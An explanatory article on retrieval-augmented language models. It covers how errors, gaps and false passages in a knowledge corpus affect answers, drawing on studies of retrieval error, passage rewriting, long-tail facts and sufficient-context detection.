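# Retrieval-augmented language models and errors in their knowledge corpus

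## How a corpus, a retriever and a language model produce an answer

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up text before it answers. The language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state without looking anything up, and this knowledge is stored in numerical weights set during training. Parametric knowledge stops at the date when training ended, and a developer cannot correct a single fact in it by editing a file. Retrieval adds a corpus that developers can edit, which is a collection of text such as Wikipedia, a company's internal documents or the open web. A search component called the retriever picks a few short passages from the corpus. The language model, called the reader in this role, then writes an answer with those passages as part of its input. Gaps and errors in the corpus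 can therefore become errors in the answer.

### From question to answer

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) asked RAG, the system that gave the technique its usual name, questions of the form "Who is the President of Peru?"

Before the system receives any questions, its developers split the corpus into passages, because the language model can process only a limited amount of text and a whole article usually contains far more than is needed to answer a question. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on related topics get similar vectors. An index stores the vectors for fast search.

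When a user asks a question, an encoder turns it into a vector as well. The retriever scores each passage by the inner product of the two vectors (the sum of their position-by-position products) and returns the *k* passages with the highest scores, often five or ten. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Both methods measure how well a passage fits the question without checking whether the passage is true.

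The reader receives the question with the passages and writes the answer. In a Wikipedia copy from December 2018, the relevant passages name Martín Vizcarra, who took office as president of Peru that March. A copy from December 2016 names Pedro Pablo Kuczynski. To test how far answers follow such changes, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between the two dates. They asked the same trained model about each post, once with each copy, so that only the corpus differed. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. With the copies swapped, the scores fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

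The reader can also answer some questions correctly when no retrieved passage contains the answer. On Natural Questions, a test set of real Google queries, the RAG model did so for 11.8% of such questions. It must have relied on knowledge stored in its parameters or on clues in the passages.

### The top-*k* formula

RAG had a close predecessor. A few months earlier, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, had trained a retriever and a reader together at Google. They hid words in ordinary text, let the model retrieve passages to help fill the blanks, and adjusted the retriever to favour passages that made the hidden word more probable. Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, started from a retriever and a text-generating model that already existed and trained the pair further on questions and answers. Both papers describe the answer by the same approximation, given here in the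 notation of Lee, Oh and Thorne (2023), in *Knowledge Corpus Error in Question Answering*:

$$p(a \mid q) \;\approx \sum_{c \,\in\, \mathrm{TopK}(\mathcal{Z},\, q)} p(a \mid q, c)\; p(c \mid q)$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* a possible answer, *c* a passage and 𝒵 the corpus. The terms mean the following:

- p(a|q) is the probability that the whole system gives answer *a* to question *q*.
- TopK(𝒵, q) is the set of *k* passages that the retriever scores highest.
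- p(c|q) is the weight of passage *c*, which the retriever obtains by converting its scores into positive numbers that sum to one.
- p(a|q,c) is the probability that the reader gives answer *a* when it has passage *c* in view.

A full calculation would sum over every passage in the corpus. Guu and colleagues approximate it by summing over only the top *k*, reasoning that nearly all other passages have a weight close to zero. A corpus also contains only a small part of the text that could exist, and Lee and colleagues call the loss from that restriction knowledge corpus error.

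In an example from REALM, the model had to fill the blank in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with straightedge and compass "because 3 is a ___ prime". BERT, a language model without retrieval, gave the right word, "Fermat", a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. Given a passage about the Fermat prime 257, REALM gave it a probability of 1.0. The weighted sum over all eight retrieved candidates was 0.129, because the helpful passage had only part of the weight. A false passage is weighted in the same way. It affects the answer only if it is among the top *k* retrieved, and its effect then depends on its weight and on how much probability the reader gives the answer it supports.

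### How current systems differ

Many current systems no longer compute this sum, though the formula still describes what the answer depends on. They join the top passages into one prompt, which a general-purpose model processes as a whole. Before that step, a reranker, a scoring model that is slower but more accurate than the retriever, often discards the weaker passages.

A larger change is that models now search repeatedly. *Deep research* products work this way, and *SearchArt* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research and Gemini Deep Research as prominent examples. According to *SearchSwarm* (2026), one reason is that writing a good query takes some familiarity with the material surrounding the answer, which the model may get only from its first results. In the system that Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) describe in *CORE*, the model at each turn issues a new query, asks for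 more text around something it has already found, or gives its final answer. For each query, the system shortlists 300 passages, reranks them and returns one short excerpt from each of the best ten. Every result stays in the model's context for the rest of the session, so a faulty passage found early can influence later queries as well as the answer.

Repeated search also increases the amount of text that reaches the reader. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave models 830 hard questions and a fixed corpus of about 100,000 web documents. With the best retriever tested, GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question. Each search returned five results, so GPT-5 received more than a hundred results per question, counting repeats, whereas REALM answered from five passages.

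Some agents don't use a retriever. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, let models search the raw files with command-line tools such as grep, which finds exact strings. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 69.0% to 80.0%. The gain came less from finding more of the right documents than from searching them more closely. Such an agent is not limited to a retriever's top *k* results, but it can still use only what is in the corpus.

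### Where an answer can go wrong

A wrong answer can start in the corpus, the retriever or the language model. For *Data Quality Challenges in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Müller, Holstein and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who build these systems for companies. One consultant said that a collection of German contracts is enough for a firm working only with German contracts. Once the firm expands worldwide, the corpus lacks its Middle East contracts, and the system's answers are incomplete however good the retriever and the language model are.

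*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of retrieval and reader errors. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the paper's system gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography. The corpus contained a passage explaining that the country faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of the world's typhoons form, but the retriever scored it too low because it said "the country" and never named the Philippines. In an example of reader error, the system was asked which of two companies had changed its board earlier. The model chose a company that the model itself said had made the change in December 2021, although the other had done so in October.

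Leung and colleagues group 16 types of error into four stages, which are chunking (cutting documents into passages), retrieval, reranking and generation. The Philippines case counts as a chunking error because the cut separated the sentence from the text that names the country. To see how common each stage's errors are, they ran a typical pipeline on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and it gave 832 wrong answers. An automatic classifier built on language models assigned each wrong answer to a stage, and the researchers labelled a subset by hand.

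| Stage at fault | Labelled by hand (377 wrong answers) | Labelled automatically (832 wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 77 (20%) | 239 (29%) |
| Retrieval | 161 (43%) | 262 (31%) |
| Reranking | 46 (12%) | 59 (7%) |
| Generation | 93 (25%) | 272 (33%) |

The classifier agreed with the human label in only 57.8% of cases, so its column is a rough guide, but by either count at least two thirds of the errors arose before the reader generated any text. The shares also come from a single pipeline with a small reader (Llama-3-8B) and little tuning. When Leung and colleagues improved the chunking and passed more passages to the reader, the number of wrong answers fell to 534, and more than half of those arose during generation.

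Chen and colleagues separated retrieval from reading more cleanly. Human annotators had checked that their corpus held the evidence for every question, which rules out gaps in the corpus as a cause of wrong answers. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25 and 35.4% with a stronger retriever. When the researchers gave it all the evidence documents, it reached 93.5%. Most of its wrong answers therefore came from failing to find the evidence. Both the retriever and the model can cause this failure, since the model writes the queries and decides when to stop searching.

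None of these figures covers faults in the corpus, which Leung and colleagues deliberately exclude from their scheme. The scheme would have trouble detecting them anyway, because its classifier records a generation error when it finds no passage that supports the reference answer. A fact missing from the corpus would therefore count as the language model's error. False statements in the corpus would be even harder to detect, because the reference answers come from the same documents, and a system that repeated a document's mistake would score as correct.

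Müller and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at two of the world's largest IT service companies and sorted the problems they described by the step at which they arise. The researchers' coding has 73 distinct entries for data extraction, where the company gathers its documents, and 15 to 24 for each later step. The practitioners described documents that were wrong, biased, outdated or in conflict with each other, near-duplicates with small differences, uneven coverage and malicious files. They also reported that after someone updates a document, the vectors and text of the old version can stay in the index, and the retriever keeps returning them. Checking the source documents would not reveal this fault. The counts do not show how often any fault occurs or how many answers it ruins, because the researchers did not measure either.

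### Measuring the damage

The usual score in question answering is exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer after normalisation, which typically removes differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. Exact match takes little computation but is strict, so "Martín Alberto Vizcarra" fails if the reference list has only "Martín Vizcarra". For this reason, some newer studies, including that of Chen and colleagues, use a language model to judge whether the answer agrees with the reference.

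Language modelling, the prediction of running text, has no questions to mark, so researchers report perplexity, where lower is better. They take the probability the model gave each actual next token, average the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and exponentiate the result. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

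Neither score measures how much harm a fault in the corpus does, which depends on two rates. *Exposure* is the share of questions for which a faulty passage reaches the reader, and *adoption* is the share of those exposed questions on which the reader repeats the fault. If both rates are measured only on questions the model would otherwise answer correctly, their product is the share of those answers that the fault makes wrong.

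In an invented example, a system answers 1,000 of 1,250 test questions correctly from a clean corpus, an accuracy of 80%. False passages then enter the corpus and reach the reader on 50 of those 1,000 questions, an exposure of 5%. The reader repeats the falsehood on 30 of the 50, an adoption of 60%. The false passages therefore spoil 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of the originally correct answers, and accuracy falls to 77.6%.

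Combining rates from different experiments requires care. A researcher who puts a false passage into every prompt measures only how often the language model adopts the falsehood. That rate applies to a live system only if the false passages its retriever finds are about as convincing as the planted ones. A faulty passage can also lead the model to a different wrong answer, which a count of repeated falsehoods leaves out.

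Retrieval also corrects answers, so judging whether it helps overall requires comparing it with the same model answering from parametric knowledge alone. In an invented example, the model alone answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. With retrieval, it corrects 200 of its 500 wrong answers, but false passages cause it to get 15 of the other 500 wrong. The total rises to 685 correct answers, a net gain of 185.

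Published scores usually show only the net difference in correct answers. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues reported an exact match score of 44.5 for RAG and 34.5 for T5-11B, a much larger model answering without retrieval. Per hundred questions, a ten-point gap could mean ten wrong answers corrected and no right answers lost, or 25 corrected and 15 lost. Telling these apart requires running the same model with and without retrieval and comparing its answers question by question.

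## When a more helpful passage lies outside the corpus

A retrieved passage can be true and relevant but still hard to answer from. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" The retriever's first result was a Wikipedia passage about the ancient Olympic Games, held at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia. The passage contains the expected answer, Olympia, but a reader has to guess that Zeus was the city's patron. A passage written by a language model for the same question began "Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia".

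The second passage was not in the corpus, so no retriever could have returned it. Lee and colleagues call this kind of loss knowledge corpus error. The term does not imply that anything in the corpus is false.

### Generating passages instead of retrieving them

Yu and colleagues tested how well a model answers questions when it writes all its own passages. They had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, generate a background document for each question, then gave the document back to the same model with the question. The process uses no outside text, so any gain over answering directly comes from better use of the model's parametric knowledge. The table shows exact match scores (%) on Natural Questions and two other sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

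| Text given to InstructGPT | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| Retrieved from Wikipedia by a trained retriever | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
| Retrieved with Google | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| Generated by InstructGPT | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |

The researchers also trained a smaller reader on each set. With ten generated passages, it scored 71.6 on TriviaQA and 54.4 on WebQuestions, compared with 66.3 and 50.8 with ten Wikipedia passages. On Natural Questions, it scored lower with generated passages (45.6) than with Wikipedia passages (50.1), which they attribute mainly to questions whose answers change over time.

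Generated passages might do well because they contain the answer more often, or because they are easier to use when they do. To isolate ease of use, Yu and colleagues kept only the questions for which both the retrieved and the generated passages contained the answer. The trained reader's accuracy on these questions was still one to three percentage points higher with generated passages than with the better of two retrieved alternatives, so a passage's wording made some difference even when it contained the answer.

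### Two approximations

Lee and colleagues explain such results by deriving the top-*k* formula in two steps from a sum over all possible text:

$$p(a \mid q) \;=\; \sum_{c \,\in\, V^*} p(a \mid q, c)\, p(c \mid q) \;\approx\; \sum_{c \,\in\, \mathcal{Z}} p(a \mid q, c)\, p(c \mid q) \;\approx \sum_{c \,\in\, \mathrm{TopK}(\mathcal{Z},\, q)} p(a \mid q, c)\, p(c \mid q)$$

Here *V\** is the infinite set of all strings that the model's tokens can form. The first approximation cuts the sum from all possible strings to the corpus 𝒵, which introduces knowledge corpus error. The second cuts it further to the top *k* passages, which introduces retrieval error. A better retriever or a larger *k* reduces retrieval error but not knowledge corpus error, because the system still chooses from the same corpus.

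Bayes' rule shows what happens to a passage outside the corpus:

$$p(c \mid q) \;\propto\; p(q \mid c)\, p(c)$$

The prior p(c) is the probability of the passage before anyone asks the question, and p(q|c) is the probability of the question given the passage. Retrieval in effect sets p(c) to zero for every passage outside the corpus. The product p(c)p(q|c) is then zero however well the passage fits the question, so the generated passage about Zeus gets no weight. A language model that writes passages can give that passage a positive probability.

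The zero prior also protects the reader, because *V\** contains false passages as well as true ones, and a model that writes its own passages may produce either. For any question, *V\** also contains a passage that states the correct answer, so a more helpful passage exists for almost every question that a reader gets wrong, even if the corpus is excellent. Knowledge corpus error therefore exists almost by definition. An experiment can measure how much a system gains from passages that someone can write without being told the answer. Rewording the corpus does not help when there is a coverage gap, meaning that the needed fact is missing from the corpus altogether.

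### The paraphrase experiment

To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 each question with its gold passage in June 2023 and asked for a paraphrase "in your own words to answer the given question". Each model then answered the questions from the original passage, from GPT-3.5's rewrite and from Claude's rewrite. If the gold passage is the best one in the corpus, as the researchers assumed, there is no retrieval error, so any gain from rewriting reflects a reduction in knowledge corpus error.

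The experiments used 2,532 questions from Natural Questions, each answerable from a single passage, and 1,531 from HotPotQA, each combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They also used 2,290 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require unstated reasoning steps, and 926 multiple-choice questions from QASC, each built from two facts. The scores below are percentages, with exact match for Natural Questions and HotPotQA and accuracy for the other two. The name before each colon is the model that read the text.

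| Question set | GPT-3.5: gold | GPT-3.5: GPT-3.5's rewrite | GPT-3.5: Claude's rewrite | Claude: gold | Claude: GPT-3.5's rewrite | Claude: Claude's rewrite | Average gap as printed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.9 | 39.9 | 44.3 | 18.3 | 21.3 | 35.5 | +3.1 |
| HotPotQA | 36.3 | 38.6 | 43.4 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 54.2 | +4.8 |
| StrategyQA | 54.6 | 56.4 | 70.5 | 68.9 | 75.5 | 76.5 | +8.0 |
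| QASC | 95.7 | 92.4 | 91.1 | 86.3 | 75.7 | 76.9 | −7.0 |

On the first three sets, rewriting raised 11 of the 12 scores. The exception was GPT-3.5's score on Natural Questions, which fell from 40.9 with the gold passages to 39.9 with the model's own rewrites. Both readers did better with Claude's rewrites than with GPT-3.5's on all three sets, so the gain depends heavily on which model does the rewriting.

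The paper's abstract reports a gain of "10% - 13%", which is relative. On StrategyQA, the gap of 8.0 points is 12.9% of 61.75, the mean score with gold passages. The same calculation gives 11.5% for HotPotQA and 10.6% for Natural Questions. The 10.6% is doubtful because at least one number in the Natural Questions row must be wrong, since the row's four differences average 5.65 points rather than the printed 3.1.

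Rewriting lowered every score on QASC, and Lee and colleagues offer two reasons. First, the gold passages there are pairs of facts that people picked by hand from cleaned sources, so they already represent the best that retrieval could return. Second, the wrong answer options misled the rewriters. For the question "What are pollens?" the correct option was "antigens that cause allergy", but GPT-3.5's rewrite also described pollens as building blocks of organisms, made of nucleotides, which are ideas from two of the wrong options. GPT-3.5 answered correctly from the original facts but incorrectly from the rewrite.

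### Three explanations for the gain

Lee and colleagues read a sample of the rewrites and concluded that the gain comes partly from their being more focused. Wikipedia articles cover a subject in general, so their passages contain much that is irrelevant to a particular question. For a question about who plays Charles in the television series *The Haves and the Have Nots*, the gold passage includes an explosion and a character's plans for revenge, whereas Claude's rewrite opens with "Charles, played by Nick Sager".

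They also saw rewrites bring together facts that a model would otherwise have to connect through chained reasoning. A HotPotQA question asks whose death the figure on a US Marine squadron's logo foretells. One Wikipedia article identifies the figure as a banshee, and another explains that a banshee heralds the death of a family member. Claude's rewrite put the two facts in consecutive sentences.

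Their remaining explanation is that encyclopedias rarely include common sense. A StrategyQA question asks whether Bruce Lee was absent from the University of Washington's 1964 graduation ceremony. The gold passages record that he studied there, dropped out in early 1964 and moved to Oakland, but do not mention the ceremony. To answer yes, a reader has to add that someone who drops out of a university probably won't attend its graduation. Claude's rewrite supplied that step by concluding that he "probably did not attend", so the reader only had to match this conclusion to the question.

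### Whether the gold passage was the best in the corpus

The assumption that makes retrieval error zero may not hold. Annotators mark a passage as gold because it supports the answer, without comparing it with everything else in the corpus. When a question in Natural Questions had several gold passages, Lee and colleagues used the first one that contained a reference answer.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looked for passages that are useful to a particular model, meaning that the model answers wrongly without the passage and correctly with it. Across four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, only about half of the human-annotated gold passages for Natural Questions were useful, partly because no passage can count as useful when the model already answers correctly without it.

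Their accuracy scores are more informative. When each model received only the gold passages useful to it, it answered 74.0% to 79.2% of the questions correctly. When the researchers added useful passages from the retriever's top 20 results, accuracy rose to between 78.6% and 82.2%. So for about 3% to 5% of questions, the corpus contained a passage that worked where the gold passages did not. Some of these successes could be luck, since 20 more passages give a model 20 more chances to answer correctly. Still, the gain is about as large as the one Lee and colleagues got from rewriting on Natural Questions, and it came from text already in Wikipedia.

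Lee and colleagues' account of QASC raises the same doubt. They write that its hand-picked facts eliminate retrieval error. If this is why QASC differs from the other three datasets, the gold passages in those datasets must leave some retrieval error, and part of the gain on them is not due to knowledge corpus error.

### What the rewriter added

The rewriter received the question and an instruction to paraphrase the passage in order to answer it, so some rewrites contain an answer that the original did not state. One StrategyQA question asks whether Lamborghini's fastest model can win a race against a Porsche 911, and neither reader answered it correctly from the gold passages. GPT-3.5's rewrite listed the two cars' specifications, and Claude answered correctly from it but GPT-3.5 did not. Claude's rewrite compared the specifications and concluded that the Lamborghini "would probably win",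 and both readers answered correctly from it.

A rewriter can also add facts from its parametric knowledge. For a question about what the pearl symbolises in the Bible, the gold passage states where the Parable of the Pearl appears and that the parable illustrates the value of the Kingdom of Heaven. Claude's rewrite adds that a merchant sells all his possessions to buy the pearl, which is part of the parable but not in the passage.

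The rewriter also had much more room to reason than the reader. On HotPotQA and StrategyQA, the rewriter could write up to 300 tokens and the reader only 10. With the gold passages, GPT-3.5 scored 54.6% on StrategyQA, not far above the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. A reader allowed to reason for 300 tokens over the original passage might have gained as much as one given a rewrite.

Lee and colleagues did not run three conditions that would have separated these effects. The rewriter could have received the question without the passage, to show how much it could supply on its own. It could have received the passage without the question, to show how much clearer wording alone helps. The reader could have received the original passage with space to reason. Without these conditions, their gain combines better wording with reasoning and knowledge from the rewriter.

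### Whether the corpus or the reader was at fault

A passage is helpful only to some reader, so the size of knowledge corpus error depends on the reader as well as the corpus. Lee and colleagues' own HotPotQA results suggest that the original passages usually held enough information. They counted how often the two readers were right or wrong together:

| Text given to both readers | Both correct | Only one correct | Both wrong |
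|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passages | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's rewrites | 33% | 23% | 44% |
| Claude's rewrites | 39% | 19% | 42% |

With Claude's rewrites, the share of questions that both readers answered correctly rose by 12 points, but the share that neither could answer fell by only one point. On balance, rewriting mostly helped each reader with questions that the other could already answer from the gold passages.

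The scoring method probably explains some of the gain on Natural Questions. Every gold passage in that test contained a reference answer, yet Claude 1's exact match score was only 18.3. Zhang and colleagues gave four models gold passages for questions from the same collection and accepted any response that contained the reference answer. Those models scored 67% to 74%. Claude 1 may often have found the answer but phrased it in a way that exact match rejects. If so, a rewrite could raise the score by prompting a shorter answer.

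Later work with other readers, such as *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026), also finds that weaker models gain most from reworked text.

One study gave a range of readers the same evidence in full and in summary. The gap between the best and worst readers was 31.8 points with the full text and 7.8 points with the summaries. Average scores rose with the summaries, mostly because the weaker readers improved.

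Chained reasoning is less of an obstacle for current models. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid two facts among unrelated sentences in inputs of about 2,000 tokens and asked questions that required both. Every frontier model they tested gave the right answer and cited the right lines in at least 98% of trials. But the test used only ten hand-written pairs of facts, and joining two stated facts is easier than supplying an unstated one, which the Bruce Lee question requires.

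The case for focus has better support. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped substantially across five models when irrelevant text separated the evidence from the question, even though the models could reproduce the evidence exactly. Those inputs were long, however, and the irrelevant text in a single Wikipedia paragraph may reduce accuracy much less. It is also unclear whether rewriting helps by making a text shorter or clearer. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) notes that compression does both, so studies of compression cannot separate the two effects.

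### Adding rewritten passages to the corpus

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they rewrote only gold passages, which may differ greatly from what a retriever returns, and that they did not offer a practical way to combine retrieval with generation. They also tested only question answering, not language modelling. One practical option is to add the rewritten passages to the corpus in advance so that a retriever can find them.

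Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WRITEBACK-RAG*, supplemented Wikipedia with new passages written from its existing ones. They ran a system on training questions with and without retrieval and kept the questions on which retrieval improved the answer, about 14% of those from Natural Questions. For each of these, they tested the retrieved passages one at a time and selected the ones that helped. A language model then merged the selected passages into one short encyclopedic passage, averaging 87 tokens on Natural Questions. They indexed the new passages beside the original corpus, and the retriever returned the five best results across both.

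This is a stricter test than the paraphrase experiment, because the rewriter never saw the test questions. Accuracy rose in all 48 combinations of six datasets, four retrieval methods and two readers, by 2.14 points on average. The gain was 4.8 points on FEVER, a fact-checking set, and 3.0 on Natural Questions, but only 1.0 on HotPotQA. Lee and colleagues had gained 4.8 points on HotPotQA when their rewriter could see the question. The readers and set-ups differ, but the smaller gain here is consistent with the suspicion that much of the earlier gain came from the rewriter working on the question.

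Lu and colleagues considered whether their method leaks answers into the corpus. They used the reference answers to select the rewriter's source passages, but the rewriter did not see those answers. They argue that a passage tailored to one training question would rarely rank highly for a different test question. They also found that passages produced with one retrieval method helped another about as much, which suggests that the benefit comes from the text rather than from a particular retrieval method. Neither argument rules out a benefit from training questions that closely resemble test questions.

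Their gain does not measure knowledge corpus error alone. A rewritten passage may help because the reader understands it more easily or because the retriever ranks it higher, which reduces retrieval error. Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment*, used language models to write relevant documents that were easier to retrieve than the existing ones. But Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, found that letting a model modify documents brought little benefit unless they trained it to rewrite queries and documents together.

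The two readers in Lu and colleagues' experiment had 8 and 12 billion parameters, so a frontier model could gain less. When a model invents a detail while rewriting a passage for one question, the mistake normally affects only that answer. Lu and colleagues' method adds the passage to the corpus, so the retriever can return it for any later question. They keep the new passages in a separate index so that developers can inspect or remove them.

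## When the corpus does not contain the answer

A coverage gap exists when a fact needed for the answer appears nowhere in the corpus. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that, unlike a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks a page, a semantic search always returns its top *k* passages, even when none contains the needed fact. The reader therefore receives the closest text in the corpus and may answer from it, answer from parametric knowledge, or abstain.

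### One question, three corpora

Chen, Hua and Xiao use the question "When was Parasite's director born?" as an example. Answering it requires knowing that Bong Joon-ho directed the film and that he was born in 1969. The table extends their example to three invented corpora, all of which include the director's name and the fact that the film won an award in 2019.

| What else the corpus contains | Cause of a failure | What would fix it |
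|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Bong's age or birth | Coverage gap | Adding the fact |
| "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969", which the retriever ranks too low because the sentence does not mention the film | Retrieval error | A better retriever, a larger *k*, or a second search for the director's name |
| Only a remark that Bong turned 50 in the year the film won its award | Knowledge corpus error | Rewording, or a reader that does the subtraction |

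By Lee and colleagues' definition, the coverage gap is also a knowledge corpus error, because a passage stating the birth year could exist but is missing from the corpus. The practical difference is whether someone could write the missing passage from what the corpus already contains. A rewriter can work out 1969 from two passages in the third corpus, but with the first corpus it would have to know the year already or guess.

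A user cannot tell these cases apart, since each can produce a wrong year or "I don't know".

### Why gaps fall on rare facts

Early work on rare facts studied the knowledge that models store in their parameters. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these would be documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

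To check that the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, because the first model already did poorly on them.

Retrieval can make up for what a model has not learned, but only if the corpus covers it. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in Wikipedia and in four larger training collections, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 between the Wikipedia counts and the others. A question with few relevant documents in a model's training data therefore tends to have few in Wikipedia as well, so retrieval from Wikipedia has the least to draw on for the questions where the model most needs help. The study does not show how often a question has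 no relevant documents at all, because the researchers discarded every question for which their matching software found none, assuming that the software had made a mistake.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, 14,000 questions generated from the database Wikidata, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular each question's subject is. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 scored 19%, only three points more than a much smaller model with 20 billion parameters. A model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on these questions when it could retrieve from Wikipedia. Models have improved greatly since 2022, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent facts.

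Mallen and colleagues also compared GPT-3's answers question by question, with and without one retrieved paragraph. Retrieval changed 17% of all answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. The paragraph contained a reference answer for 88% of the first group but only 14% of the second, so most of the newly wrong answers came with paragraphs that lacked the correct one. These figures do not show how often the answer was missing from Wikipedia as well.

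### How related passages lead to wrong answers

A passage can be relevant to a question without answering it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of the question of which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause a 404 error is highly relevant but doesn't name a laboratory.

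*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context *C* as sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if some answer *A′* is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. The reader may combine facts from the context but may not invent links between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace, unless the context also says that all her children were born there. Contradictory or inconclusive text is insufficient.

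The definition does not require *A′* to be true. A passage that placed room 404 in the wrong laboratory would still be sufficient. A system can therefore apply the test without knowing the right answer, but the test cannot detect false passages.

Joren and colleagues had people label whether the context supplied with each of 115 questions was sufficient to answer it. A prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of the labels, and they then used it to label three question sets. Gemini labeled the context insufficient for 22.6% of questions in FreshQA, whose context came from web pages chosen to support the answers. The figure was 55.4% for MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, and about 56% for HotpotQA, where the context was the top five passages from Wikipedia.

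The results on the human-labelled questions, in percent, show how models respond:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
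| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Every model was wrong more often when the context was insufficient, although GPT-4o's error rate rose by less than three percentage points. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so one answer changes a model's error rate on them by about two percentage points.

On the three larger sets, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could get right by chance. For others, the model had learned the answer in training, or the context supplied one of the facts needed and the model had learned the rest. A system that abstained whenever its context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

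Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of context makes models more confident. When they added retrieved text, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from abstaining on 100% of questions to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 84.1% to 52%. Part of that drop is desirable, because much of the added text contained the answer. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers all the questions and the second only those with insufficient context, which are probably harder.

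Telling models to abstain helps only partly. Chen, Hua and Xiao instructed 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions that had insufficient evidence. The most cautious model, Phi-4, also refused 18.3% of the questions that it had enough evidence to answer.

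### Checking the evidence before answering

A system can check whether its evidence is sufficient before it answers. This is hardest when the evidence is on the question's topic but does not contain the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao tested a simple score, the number of words a question shares with a passage, on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short texts. They measured how often an answerable question scored higher than an unanswerable one. It did in 99.3% of pairs when the unanswerable question was about something else, but in only 57.3% when people had written the unanswerable question about the same passage, close to the 50% expected by chance.

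Their own method, RINSE, combines three scores, which measure whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges the passages sufficient when it reads them together. Averaged over six datasets, RINSE ranked the sufficient evidence higher in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient.

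Methods that judge the evidence from a model's answer can fail to separate what the passages contain from what the model already knows. NeoQA uses invented news stories, so the model cannot already know the answers. Four such methods ranked the sufficient evidence higher in only 50.3% to 52.0% of NeoQA pairs, compared with 77.3% for RINSE.

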